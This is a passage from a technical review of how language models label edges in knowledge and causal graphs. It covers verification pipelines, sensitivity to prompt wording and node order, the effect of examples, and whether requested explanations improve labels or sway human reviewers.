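Newer systems do reject many proposals. In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Expert-Level Reasoning for Neuroscience* (2026), two small models checked 8,000 triplets against a textbook, and 1,843 failed because at least one model rejected them. But that count doesn't show whether the models rejected the right ones.

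Duran and colleagues provide a better test with a recent model, GPT-6 Luna. It proposed 6,428 edges from web pages, each with a quotation, after instructions to include doubtful cases. According to the answer key, the page didn't support 1,615 of them, about a quarter. The pipeline then applied fixed rules and further model calls, including a vote among five of them. The edges it kept had a precision of 0.94 and a recall of 0.71, which implies roughly the following:

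| | Supported by the page | Not supported |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kept | 3,420 | 220 |
| Rejected | 1,390 | 1,400 |

The pipeline accepted about 14% of the unsupported edges, the same share as GPT-3.5 with Wikidata in the 2024 test. But the pipeline's edges were probably harder to reject, because a model had already found a quotation that seemed to support them. Precision would have been much lower, about 37%, if only one in ten proposed edges had been supported.

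The answer key is uncertain. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted it, Claude Opus 5 rechecked every verdict on whether a page supports an edge, and one of the researchers read a subset. The recheck reversed 14% of the verdicts, more than twice the 6% error rate among the edges that the pipeline kept. Since two strong models disagreed this often, the precision of 0.94 could be off by several points.

Scoring against a human-made list would have been worse. The software marketplace that worked with the researchers keeps its own list of customers and integrations, and the pipeline's precision against it was only 0.34. But most of the apparent inventions were gaps in the list. According to the answer key, at least one page supported 716 of the 803 links that the pipeline kept and the list lacked.

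A model can also accept an edge because it already knows the fact, even if the passage doesn't state it. In a small test, *TRIAGE* (TahmasebiMoradi, Schott and Royer, 2026) found that a capable model could still answer from memory when the retrieved part of a graph lacked the necessary evidence. A correct answer therefore doesn't prove that the model used the evidence. Researchers can test for this by including edges that are true but missing from the passage. A model relying on the passage should reject them.

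A source can also support a false edge. In an example from *OMNIA* (Ieng, Sahri and colleagues, 2026), "chloroquine treats SARS-CoV-2" counts as a valid edge because a source reports that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved the drug for emergency use against COVID-19. The agency withdrew that authorisation in June 2020 after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work. The quotation would still pass every check against the source, and a careful reader might also accept the edge.

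## Prompt wording, node descriptions and the number of examples

A model's label depends on the prompt as well as on the two nodes. Some of this is desirable, since adding "directly" to "does smoking cause shortness of breath?" may change the right answer. But rewording "does smoking cause" as "is smoking a cause of" should not change the label. Studies of prompt sensitivity sometimes count both kinds of change together, which can make models look less stable than they are.

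| Part of the prompt | Example of a change | Does it alter the question? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the relation | "causes" becomes "directly causes" | Yes |
| Paraphrase | "decide whether" becomes "determine whether" | No |
| Order of the nodes | The effect appears before the cause | Not if each node keeps its role |
| Node descriptions | "dysp" becomes "shortness of breath" | Only if they add evidence about the edge |
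| Output format | A score replaces a yes or no | Only if the possible answers change |
| Examples | Five labelled pairs come first | Not on purpose, but they can shift what counts as an edge |

The prompt in *Sequential Causal Discovery with Noisy Language Model Priors* (2025) tells the model that it is an expert, lists and describes all the variables, and offers four answers. Two state that one variable "affects/causes" the other and probably influences it directly. The others are that there is no causal relationship and "do not know". No answer fits an indirect link, such as the one from viral exposure to a positive test, so if a small rewording changed the model's label for this pair, the question would be partly at fault.

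### Sixteen prompts for the same task

*Prompt Design Matters for Computational Social Science Tasks but in Unpredictable Ways* (Atreja, Ashkinaze and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large experiment on prompt design. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), Google's PaLM 2 and the small open model Falcon-7B produced 362,928 annotations across four tasks: flagging toxic comments, rating the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news headlines by how they framed a story, and deciding how one tweet responded to another. The prompts varied in whether they defined the labels, whether they requested a label or a numerical score for each label, whether they requested an explanation, and whether they used the full instructions or a version about half as long. Each task had 16 prompts except sentiment, which had eight because its labels had no published definitions.

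The tweet task is closest to edge labelling because each pair of tweets gets the label "support", "deny", "query" or "comment". The table gives the percentage of correct labels, averaged over the other choices.

| Prompt choice | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Label → score | 69.9 → 53.4 | 67.4 → 53.2 |
| No definitions → definitions | 61.8 → 61.5 | 61.7 → 60.9 |
| No explanation → explanation | 59.6 → 63.7 | 62.6 → 60.0 |
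| Full instructions → short version | 63.4 → 60.0 | 61.6 → 61.0 |

Asking for scores reduced accuracy the most, lowering it for both models on all four tasks. Part of PaLM 2's drop on tweets may be because 26% of its replies with scores broke the format rules and the researchers excluded them. But ChatGPT followed the rules more than 99% of the time in both formats, so its labels did get worse.

Even the best of these results is poor. Crowd workers had labelled 1,405 of the 1,675 pairs "comment", so always choosing "comment" would have been right 84% of the time. "Comment" is the closest label to "no edge" in this task. Given its total number of errors, ChatGPT must have mislabelled at least 17% of the "comment" pairs when it answered with labels, and at least 36% when it answered with scores. Switching from labels to scores therefore probably added many false edges.

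Asking ChatGPT for an explanation caused a larger shift in its labels for the film reviews. Without the request, it labelled 19.7% of the reviews neutral, close to the crowd workers' 17.6%. With the request, it labelled 54.4% of the same reviews neutral, and its accuracy fell from 46% to 36%.

Defining the labels in the prompt can improve a model's accuracy by specifying what the human annotators meant by each one. For example, ChatGPT's accuracy on news headlines rose from 53% to 68% when the prompt included the definitions that the annotators had used.

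### Rewording or a new question?

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) reports that minor design choices can shift a language model's annotations by 12 to 85 percentage points. Changing the question produced the largest shift. In most of the tests, a language model repeatedly compared the same two business models, and the researchers recorded how likely it was to choose the first.

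| Change to the prompt | Shift in percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Answer as an environmental activist, not as the founder | 85 |
| Answer as an environmental activist, not as an investor | 69 |
| Answer as the founder, not as an investor | 16 |
| Choose the better written, not the more likely to succeed | 13 |
| Turn verbs into nouns | 17 |
| Replace words with synonyms | 3 |

An activist and a founder might well favour different businesses, so the 85-point shift is weak evidence that the model is unstable. The last two rows are better evidence because the meaning stayed the same, although the shift for synonyms wasn't statistically significant. Rearranging the sentence's clauses had the largest effect of any pure rewording, with differences of 8 to 28 points from the other versions. These differences are large, but they come from a single pair of business models, and even a 28-point shift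 changes the most likely label only if it crosses 50%.

In record matching, a seemingly harmless simplification of the wording may change the question too. Peeters and colleagues tested ten prompts with six models on six datasets. Some prompts asked whether two product descriptions "match", and others asked whether they "refer to the same real-world product". Some also told the model to answer yes or no. The table shows the average F1, out of 100, for three OpenAI models.

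| Question and answer format | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same real-world product, yes or no | 88.9 | 87.0 | 85.3 |
| Same real-world product, free answer | 89.5 | 80.3 | 85.4 |
| Match, yes or no | 86.1 | 82.7 | 50.4 |
| Match, free answer | 87.9 | 63.5 | 33.7 |

GPT-4o mini did far worse when the prompt asked whether the descriptions match. Two shops can describe the same phone so differently that the descriptions arguably don't match, and the model may have been answering that stricter question. GPT-4o's scores fell most when it could answer freely. The scoring program only checks for the word "yes", so it would mark "Both describe the same phone" as wrong for a true match. Some of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording could therefore come from the scoring program.

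Some evidence also comes from typed edges. Aguda and colleagues, who labelled links between entities in company reports, ran their models twice with identical prompts, and none produced exactly the same labels both times. *When Do LLMs Actually Help?* (2026) reports that the choice of prompt affected consistency more than temperature, the setting that controls randomness.

Researchers usually test variations on their own prompt, but prompts written by different people can differ much more. Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, gave 15 people and 15 language models the same guidelines for writing prompts to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. Of the 90 prompts, 72 were usable. When GPT-4o made yes/no judgements with the human-written prompts, its kappa with the official labels averaged 0.27,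 with a standard deviation of 0.31. With the model-written prompts, the average was 0.43 and the standard deviation about 0.05, perhaps because those prompts were worded more similarly.

Arabzadeh and Clarke conclude that yes/no judgements are less sensitive to the prompt than grades from 0 to 3, but their figures for human-written prompts show more variation in yes/no judgements for all three models tested. Lower variation doesn't make grades more reliable. Mistral's grades varied little from prompt to prompt, but their kappa with the human labels was close to zero.

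One ready-made grading prompt, UMBRELA, did well with all three models. Arabzadeh and Clarke suspect it works because it divides relevance into narrower questions, such as whether the passage fits the searcher's intent, and so leaves less to the model's interpretation. A causal prompt could similarly specify that an effect is direct only if it doesn't pass through another listed variable.

### Which node comes first

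If the prompt identifies the role of each node, the order in which the nodes appear shouldn't matter.

Panahi, Kelleher and Nedumpozhimana (2026), in *When LLMs Annotate*, tested eight prompts on 750 pairs of Farsi statements. The models had to decide whether a premise implied a hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither, which is similar to choosing between support, attack and no edge. The prompts differed in the order of the statements and in the language and level of detail of the instructions, but they always labelled each statement "Premise" or "Hypothesis".

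All six models were most accurate when the premise came first. Accuracy ranged from 61% for Aya-23-35B with the hypothesis first to 83% for Claude Opus 4 with the premise first. The models also agreed less with each other when the hypothesis came first, whichever instructions they received.

To measure how much each pair's label varied, Panahi and colleagues used entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

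sensitivity = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ / log₂ 3.

Here, pₖ is the share of the eight prompts that produced label k. If all eight prompts produce the same label, the sensitivity is 0. If six produce one label and two produce another, it is 0.51. Most sensitivity scores for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o were near zero, while the open-weight models had more high scores. But Aya-23 and Qwen3-30B often gave the same wrong label under all eight prompts, so a stable label wasn't necessarily correct.

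The order of events in a supplied text can also matter. *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* tests models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 on two versions of each text, one with the cause first and one with the effect first. Some models did significantly worse when the effect came first, especially if the text only implied the causal link.

A simple test for order effects is to ask about each pair in both orders. Arabzadeh and Clarke did this when they had models choose the more relevant of two passages, and recorded a tie if the choice changed with the order.

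### Richer descriptions of the Asia graph

Short node names can be ambiguous. Adding a description may clarify the question, but it may also give away the answer. *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (Patel, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used three levels of description for the eight-variable Asia graph. The first level gave only the names, and the second added each variable's role and a brief description. The third added causal hints and information about hidden variables and common causes, which was enough to recover parts of the graph.

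For every pair, the model answered two separate queries, one about the probability of a direct edge and one about the probability of no direct edge. The two probabilities should add up to 1 but often didn't. Patel and colleagues used a decision threshold of 0.7 and classed a pair as "uncertain" if the answers were inconsistent or too close to decide between. For instance, a pair would be uncertain if the model gave both possibilities a probability of 0.5.

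Ordinary precision and recall have no place for such answers, so the study adjusts them:

adjusted precision = TP / (TP + FP + α × UN)

adjusted recall = TP / (TP + FN + β × UE).

UN is the number of unlinked pairs on which the model is uncertain, and UE is the number of true edges on which it is uncertain. The weights α and β run from 0, which ignores uncertain answers, to 1, which treats them as full errors. The adjusted F1 is the harmonic mean of the two measures.

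Suppose a model finds five of eight true edges, misses one and is uncertain about two. It also asserts two false edges and is uncertain about four unlinked pairs. Its adjusted F1 is 0.77 if both weights are 0, 0.63 if they are 0.5 and 0.53 if they are 1. In the study, moving from no penalty to the full penalty lowered GPT-4o's score by about 0.29 and that of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, by 0.44.

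With both weights at 0.5, the results were:

| Model | Names only | Richest descriptions |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.293 | 0.842 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.706 | 0.824 |

The smaller model gained much more, which suggests that the larger one had already learned most of what the descriptions supplied. But the richest descriptions contain causal hints, so models given them judge partly from supplied evidence rather than from memory alone. GPT-4.1 mini's improvement therefore doesn't show that it would do equally well with neutral descriptions.

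GPT-5.2 scored close to 1.00, and its score varied little with the level of description. However, the graph has only 56 ordered pairs and has been a standard example since the 1980s, so GPT-5.2 may have memorised the edges, as GPT-5-nano apparently had. Some weaker models drew a direct edge from smoking to shortness of breath even though the effect was described as indirect.

### What examples change

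Labelled examples illustrate the question, but they also affect how strict the model is. Peeters and Bizer (2023), in *Using ChatGPT for Entity Matching*, measured this on 433 pairs of product offers, of which 50 were matches. Half the examples in each prompt were matches. They also tried replacing the examples with four written rules, for instance that the model numbers must be the same if both are available. The counts below are calculated from their precision and recall figures.

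| Added to the prompt | Precision | Recall | True matches found | False matches |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 71.0% | 98% | 49 | 20 |
| 10 random examples | 79.7% | 94% | 47 | 12 |
| 10 hand-picked examples | 80.0% | 96% | 48 | 12 |
| 10 similar examples | 89.6% | 86% | 43 | 5 |
| 20 similar examples | 88.5% | 92% | 46 | 6 |
| Written rules | 80.3% | 98% | 49 | 12 |

Every set of examples raised ChatGPT's precision and lowered its recall. The best set, 20 pairs chosen for their similarity to the pair in question, removed 14 of the 20 false matches but also three true ones. That would be worthwhile in a sparse graph, where false edges easily outnumber true ones. However, using this set raised the cost per pair about fourteenfold, from 0.14 to 1.97 cents, and required a large pool of labelled pairs to choose from. The rules removed eight false matches without losing any true ones,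 and only doubled the cost.

Later results were less consistent. Peeters and colleagues compared six models and found that examples helped in about 61% of the combinations of model and dataset. The table compares the best result with examples to the best without them, averaged over the six datasets.

| Model | Change in F1 with examples |
|---|---:|
| GPT-4o | +3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +1.8 |
| GPT-4 | +0.9 |
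| GPT-4o mini | −5.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | −5.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | −11.4 |

Examples similar to the pair being annotated worked best for GPT-4 and GPT-4o on most datasets, while the open models usually did better with random or hand-picked examples. Mixtral gained about 10 points from written rules, but Llama 2 lost about 25.

Adding examples doesn't always help. In the Walmart study of electronics, PaLM did slightly worse with five examples per relation than with three. An example can also mislead the model, as Kumar and colleagues' skin cancer example may have done by presenting an indirect cause as an edge. Examples may provide some of the same benefit as other prompting methods. *Structured Multi-Step Reasoning for Entity Matching Using Large Language Model* (2025) reports that guided reasoning improved results on four of six datasets when the prompt had no examples, but helped less when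 it had two.

A newer study, *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026), suggests that better instructions can make examples unnecessary. Models had to decide whether two records on sanctions lists referred to the same person or organisation. A program that automatically improves prompts raised the F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 94.05 to 95.94 without any examples. Optimised prompts with two or four examples scored slightly lower, and one with eight scored the same.

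The two-point gain in F1 understates the effect of the optimised prompt. The published precision and recall imply that the prompt cut the false-positive rate from about 37% to 6%, while recall fell from 98.7% to 94.0%. About 77% of the pairs were matches, so false matches had little effect on F1. The change would matter far more in a graph where most pairs have no edge.

### Whether people are as sensitive to wording

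It seems unfair to fault models for changing their labels when the instructions change if people do the same. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, tested people and models with the same changes of wording. Paid annotators and five open-weight models rated how offensive a text was or identified the emotion in it. For each task, ten groups of people each received a different version of the instructions.

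People and models both responded strongly to new sets of labels, such as a finer scale or different words for the same emotions. This is reasonable, since a new set of labels changes the possible answers. Renaming an argument edge from "attack" to "disagree" would probably change some human labels too.

Li and colleagues conclude that typing errors and reversed labels affected people less than they affected models. Still, people's offensiveness ratings changed significantly when the labels appeared in reverse order, and their emotion labels changed when the instructions contained misspelled labels. Asking people to be careful also changed their emotion labels, but had little effect on the models.

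The human results are hard to interpret because a different group of people saw each version. Each person labelled about 20 texts, so a few unusually strict annotators could look like an effect of wording. Only ten people labelled each text under each version, whereas the researchers collected 100 answers from each model. The study therefore shows that people respond to some of the same changes as the models, but it doesn't establish precisely how much more sensitive the models are. The tasks were also subjective, and people may be more consistent when deciding whether two records describe the same phone.

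### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

Stronger models are usually less sensitive to wording. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o were the least sensitive in the Farsi study, as was Llama-3.3-70B among the five models that Li and colleagues tested. Some older models were much more sensitive. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study that found a gap of 45 percentage points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B.

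A newer model can vary more across prompts than an older one. The standard deviation of the average F1 across the ten record-matching prompts was 2.3 points for GPT-4 and 14.9 for GPT-4o, which came out more than a year later.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, changing the form of each question but keeping its meaning. The table shows the largest fall in accuracy from each type of change, in percentage points averaged over the benchmarks. The last column also includes two other changes, which added context or stray characters to the prompt.

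| Model | Paraphrases | Typing and spacing errors | Average of four types |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.4 | 6.5 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.5 | 7.5 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 5.7 | 9.3 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 9.4 | 11.5 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the least sensitive to changes in the prompt overall, but GPT-5 was more sensitive than the much smaller Qwen3 32B. GPT-5 might have done better with more time to reason. Paraphrases had little effect on most models, perhaps because GPT-4o wrote them in clear language that models handle well.

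Typing errors had a larger effect, even on the best model. They matter for graphs because the names and product titles that a script inserts into each prompt often contain mistakes, even when the instructions are spelled correctly. The frontier models in this test date from 2025, so newer ones may be less affected.

An average can also stay the same when individual labels change. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), rewording 262 prompts caused no reliable shift in the overall choices of four models, and Baumann and colleagues found that prompt choice explained very little of the risk of a wrong conclusion. But a new prompt could still remove 50 edges from a graph and add 50 others without changing the total, so anyone choosing between two prompts should compare the labels they produce for each pair of nodes.

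## Whether asking for an explanation makes the label better

Many prompts ask the model to explain its label, on the theory that having to give reasons makes an annotator more careful. The results depend a good deal on whether the explanation comes before or after the label, and on who reads the explanation.

### One edge, three prompts

The table shows three ways to ask for an explanation of the candidate edge from viral exposure to a positive test. Each prompt would also list the graph's other variables, including infection.

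| Use of the explanation | Prompt | What the explanation can change |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the label | "Does viral exposure directly cause a positive test? Think through the possible routes, then answer yes or no." | The model's label |
| Justification after the label | "Does viral exposure directly cause a positive test? Answer yes or no, then explain your answer." | Nothing, though the request for it may change the label |
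| Text for a reviewer | "A model labelled viral exposure a direct cause of a positive test. Explain this label to the expert who will check it." | The expert's label |

Each word of a model's reply depends on the words before it, so reasoning written before the label can change the label. For example, a model that would otherwise have answered yes to a direct edge from exposure to test result might first write that exposure affects the test only through infection, and then answer no. A justification written after the label can't change it, but the instruction to justify might, because it is in the prompt, which comes before the label.

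Researchers sometimes overlook that asking for a justification may affect the label even when the model writes the label first. For example, *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (Shi, Bian and colleagues, 2025) didn't measure the accuracy of replies that justify the label afterward, because the label comes first in them, just as it does in replies with no explanation.

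The order of label and reasoning can also be unclear. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* that models judging pairs of responses opened with one verdict and then reasoned their way to the other on up to 5.5% of pairs. In those cases, a script that reads only the first word would record the abandoned verdict. Many recent models also reason before they reply, so the label can come after reasoning even when the prompt asks for the label first.

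### When the reasoning comes first

The best evidence that reasoning before labeling helps comes from *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), which tested three small Qwen 3 models that can answer either directly or after written "thinking". The models picked the better of two responses and saw each pair in both orders. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, which has 4 billion parameters, along with two other ways of improving its answers.

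| Type of question | Direct answer | Seven examples | Written rubric | Thinking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Chat | 95.1% | 94.3% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 69.4% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 91.7% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 79.2% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

Thinking raised average accuracy by about 10 points for all three models. For the largest model, thinking used 1.8 times as much computation as a direct answer, while giving it seven examples used about eight times as much and added only 4.5 points. With thinking, the smallest model still did worse than guessing on difficult chat and safety.

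Thinking also made the largest model's verdicts more consistent when Jayarao and colleagues swapped the order of the responses, made the worse one longer, or added irrelevant claims, such as that 90% of people preferred one of them. Across six such tests, consistency averaged about 85% without thinking and 91% with it.

These results may not carry over fully to edges. The judges always had to choose one of two responses, so the test can't show whether thinking would make a model assert more false edges. On safety, a rubric helped the two larger models much more than thinking did. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that judging safety means applying a specific policy. Edge types such as "attacks" similarly depend on a project's own rules, so a rubric may help more than thinking there too.

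Shi and colleagues found smaller benefits on tasks that mostly require understanding a text. They tested models from the older Qwen1.5 family on five Chinese-language tasks, including identifying a text's stance, and compared direct answers with answers given after reasoning. Reasoning made almost no difference for the smallest model, but raised the average score by 1.2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1.8 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. For the largest model, it raised the stance score by 5.6 points but lowered the score on reading questions that also require common sense by 3.3 points.

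After the researchers trained the models on each task, models of every size did worse when they reasoned first than when they answered directly. The researchers examined cases where a trained model was wrong only when it reasoned. Most of these errors were misreadings rather than faulty logic. A direct answer may need only the key phrase, but the written reasoning tended to cover the whole text, which gave the model more chances to misread something.

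Stronger models may gain less from explaining their labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) removed the explanation that judges normally wrote before their verdicts. On easy comparisons, the judges generally became less consistent. On hard ones, weaker models often got much worse, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested newer models, including GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Judges were right 96.4% of the time on low reasoning effort and 96.5% on the higher default setting. On ambiguous items, accuracy was about 64% on both settings.

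Explanations can also help when a small model learns from them. In *Learning from Natural Language Explanations for Generalizable Entity Matching*, Wadhwa, Krishnan and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to match product records, with and without explanations written by a larger model. They then edited 300 matching pairs to make them non-matches, for example by changing a flash drive's capacity from 128 to 32 gigabytes. The model trained on labels alone correctly labeled 71 of the edited pairs as non-matches, and the one trained with explanations correctly labeled 164. Explanations improved the results on this real edge task, but the model still produced 136 false matches.

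### When the verdict comes first

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, provide the main evidence that asking for an explanation can make labels worse. They gave five models a written requirement and a short program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. They paired each requirement with one correct program and one faulty one. The task resembles labelling an edge from supplied evidence, with "meets" as the relation. A model that rejects a correct program misses an edge, and one that accepts a faulty program adds a false edge.

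One prompt called for only a yes or no, and another for a yes or no followed by a brief explanation. The longest called for a yes or no and then, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program. The table lists the percentage error rates in that order for two of the three benchmarks.

| Model | Correct code rejected, HumanEval | Correct code rejected, MBPP | Faulty code accepted, MBPP |
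|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 → 58.5 → 73.2 | 35.9 → 74.1 → 87.9 | 3.7 → 0.0 → near 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 → 34.1 → 36.0 | 58.5 → 55.7 → 62.3 | 6.6 → 6.9 → 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6 → 23.2 → 34.1 | 34.7 → 35.1 → 39.6 | 10.3 → 11.1 → 7.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3 → 86.6 → 84.1 | 74.7 → 91.9 → 88.2 | 3.6 → 0.4 → 1.9 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9 → 31.1 → 48.8 | 60.9 → 47.8 → 74.3 | 5.3 → 7.1 → 4.3 |

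Every model rejected more correct programs with the longest prompt than with the shortest, and this also held on the third benchmark, QuixBugs. Asking only for an explanation had a much less consistent effect. GPT-4o and Llama rejected far more correct programs, Gemini barely changed, and Mistral rejected fewer. So the study is stronger evidence against asking for explanations and fixes together than against asking for explanations alone.

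Every prompt asked for the verdict first, so these changes must have come from the request for an explanation rather than from the explanation's text. Jin and Chen acknowledge that the longer prompts may have signalled a stricter standard, such as good programming practice. They also used only one wording of each prompt, so part of the effect could come from that wording.

Asking for an explanation can make the graph more precise even when it leads to fewer correct verdicts. With the yes/no prompt, GPT-4o accepted 64% of the correct MBPP programs and 3.7% of the faulty ones. At those rates, it would find about 256 of the 400 edges in the 200-node graph and add about 1,460 false ones, for a precision of 15%. When asked for an explanation, it accepted only 26% of the correct programs but none of the 513 faulty ones. It would then find only 104 true edges. With no errors in 513 programs, the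 false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, which would add about 230 false edges, so the precision would be at least 31%. Someone who wanted a short list of trustworthy edges might therefore prefer to ask for an explanation. This wouldn't work for every model, since Claude's false-acceptance rate on MBPP hardly changed.

Jin and Chen also tested whether each explanation supported its own verdict. GPT-4o compared the two without judging the program, and marked the explanation as consistent, contradictory or unclear. With the shorter explanation prompt, it marked only 10 of GPT-4o's own roughly 1,000 MBPP explanations as contradictory or unclear, compared with 60 of Claude's and 141 of Gemini's. When GPT-4o contradicted itself, it had usually rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. Gemini usually did the opposite, accepting a program and then describing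 a fault in it. Software that stores only edge labels would miss these cases, so it seems worth flagging any edge whose explanation contradicts its label.

Even when a model correctly rejected a faulty program, its explanation could be wrong. Across models and benchmarks, the explanations matched the recorded symptom 91% to 100% of the time but the recorded type of fault only 38% to 75%. The symptom is easier to match because "incorrect output" fits many faults. The test for the type of fault may also be too strict. In one example, a loop that counts digits stops when a number reaches 12 instead of 0. The model identified this error, but its explanation counted as a mismatch because it described the fault as missing logic rather than a wrong value.

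### Do requests for reasons invite the thing to be explained?

Asking a model to explain a fault may encourage it to find one. If so, asking it to explain a link might encourage it to assert one, and the same technique would cause missed edges in code review and false edges in a causal graph. None of these studies tested this hypothesis directly.

*EVADE* (2025) asked models to explain each possible relation between two statements. They produced explanations for nearly every label, including ones that people would be unlikely to choose, so having to give a reason evidently does little to prevent a wrong label. Kumar and colleagues' prompt with worked reasoning also produced the most confident false edges, though its examples differed in other ways too.

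Other results fit less well. In their shorter explanation prompt, Jin and Chen asked why the program did or didn't meet the requirement. That wording favours neither answer, yet GPT-4o's wrongful rejections roughly doubled, while Mistral's fell. When Atreja and colleagues asked ChatGPT to explain its ratings of film reviews, it labelled far more reviews neutral, which looks more like caution than a search for something to explain.

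Researchers could test the hypothesis directly by giving a model the same candidate pairs under two prompts that both request the label first. One prompt would ask for an explanation only if the answer is yes, and the other only if it is no. If the hypothesis is right, the model should label more pairs as edges under the first prompt.

### Comparing rival explanations

One way to avoid a one-sided request is to have the model consider several accounts of a link. *GENESIS* (Thorat, Kolla and colleagues, 2026) does this for causal graphs. It combines a language model's suggestions with measurements of the variables, and first tries to settle each edge statistically. If an edge is still uncertain, it checks whether each node belongs to the other's "Markov blanket", the smallest set of variables that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about a node. The system estimates this set both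 from the data and with a language model, and keeps the edge if both estimates place each node in the other's blanket.

If the edge fails that check, GPT-5 writes five rival accounts of it. For smoking and shortness of breath, they are:

- smoking directly irritates the airways
- smoking causes bronchitis, which causes shortness of breath
- smoking causes lung cancer, which causes shortness of breath
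- smoking acts through a longer chain of variables
- a third variable causes both.

A different model, Gemini 3 Pro, then receives these accounts along with the statistical evidence and decides whether to keep the direct edge. Thorat and colleagues use different models for the two steps so that the second is less likely to share the first's mistakes.

This seems well suited to the confusion between direct and indirect causes, but there is little evidence yet that it works. Thorat and colleagues list every edge the system kept in one set of graphs. The final comparison settled two of the nine edges kept in the Asia graph, three of the 26 in Child, and none in the other three graphs. All five were correct. The list leaves out rejected edges, so it can't show whether Gemini discarded true ones. They also don't report how well the system does without the rival accounts.

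All eight false edges on the list came from the earlier steps. Two of them run directly from tuberculosis and lung cancer to shortness of breath in the Asia graph, although the reference graph routes both effects through another node. The step that uses rival accounts should catch this kind of error, but both edges had passed the Markov blanket check and never reached it.

The plausibility of the rival explanations also matters. In the smoking example, the common cause is a visit to Asia, which is hardly a plausible cause of smoking, so rejecting it gives little evidence about whether the edge is direct. The sample instructions to Gemini also explain when to prefer a common cause, but not when to prefer an indirect effect.

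*GENESIS* needed an average of 0.33 corrections on Asia with 1,000 measurements, slightly fewer than the best rival method's 0.66. On Child, it needed 6.83, while another method that uses a language model needed 2.83. The published list of Asia edges would need three corrections. None of the six runs behind the average can have needed that many, so the list probably comes from another run. Thorat and colleagues emphasise that every edge comes with a recorded justification, but the false edges have one too.

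### What explanations do to human reviewers

An explanation could help a reviewer spot a bad edge by exposing a weak argument for it, but it could also make the edge more convincing. Which effect is stronger matters most when people check a model's edges before adding them to the graph.

Explanations often contain mistakes. Wadhwa and colleagues examined 300 explanations that a model had written for product pairs after being told the correct label. About 11% didn't follow from the records and the label, and 15% contained information found in neither. In Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models*, Llama 3.1 70B used evidence about related and neighbouring languages to predict whether a language has a certain feature. Annotators thought 20.9% of its explanations contradicted the evidence in the prompt, though they agreed only moderately about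 which ones. Some of the faulty explanations accompanied correct predictions, so a reviewer who rejected every label with a faulty explanation would reject some correct labels.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested the effect on people more directly by showing them correct and incorrect answers from a model. Explanations made people more likely to rely on both kinds of answer, more confident, and less likely to ask a follow-up question. The experiment involved answering questions, not labelling edges, but the same effect would be harmful in a sparse graph.

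Suppose reviewers check the model's 2,330 predicted edges in the 200-node graph, 360 of which are true. Without explanations, they accept 80% of the true edges and 20% of the false ones, which leaves 288 true and 394 false. If explanations raise both acceptance rates by 10 points, the reviewers keep 324 true edges and 591 false ones. Precision falls from 42% to 35%, even though the reviewers agree with the model's labels more often.

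For this reason, higher agreement is weak evidence that explanations help. In *Closing the Loop*, Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues (2023) asked volunteers to decide whether 200 Instagram posts were sponsored. Some saw ChatGPT's explanations, which highlighted key phrases but left out its label. The share of posts that a group labelled unanimously was 8 percentage points higher with explanations. Four people labelled the posts both ways, and their majority label matched ChatGPT's 78.5% of the time without explanations and 87% with them.

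The study measures accuracy only by how often people recognised posts with an explicit advertising hashtag, which is a limited test. The rate rose from 90.6% to 93.8%, or about one more post out of 32. Bertaglia and colleagues warn that annotators who agree could all be making the same mistake.

People can also shift towards a model's labels without reading its reasons. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowd workers who saw a model's suggested labels chose labels much closer to the model's than workers who didn't see them. The Walmart labeller who changed 110 labels had seen both PaLM's labels and its explanations, so it is unclear which caused the changes. To separate the two effects, an experiment would need a group that sees only the labels.

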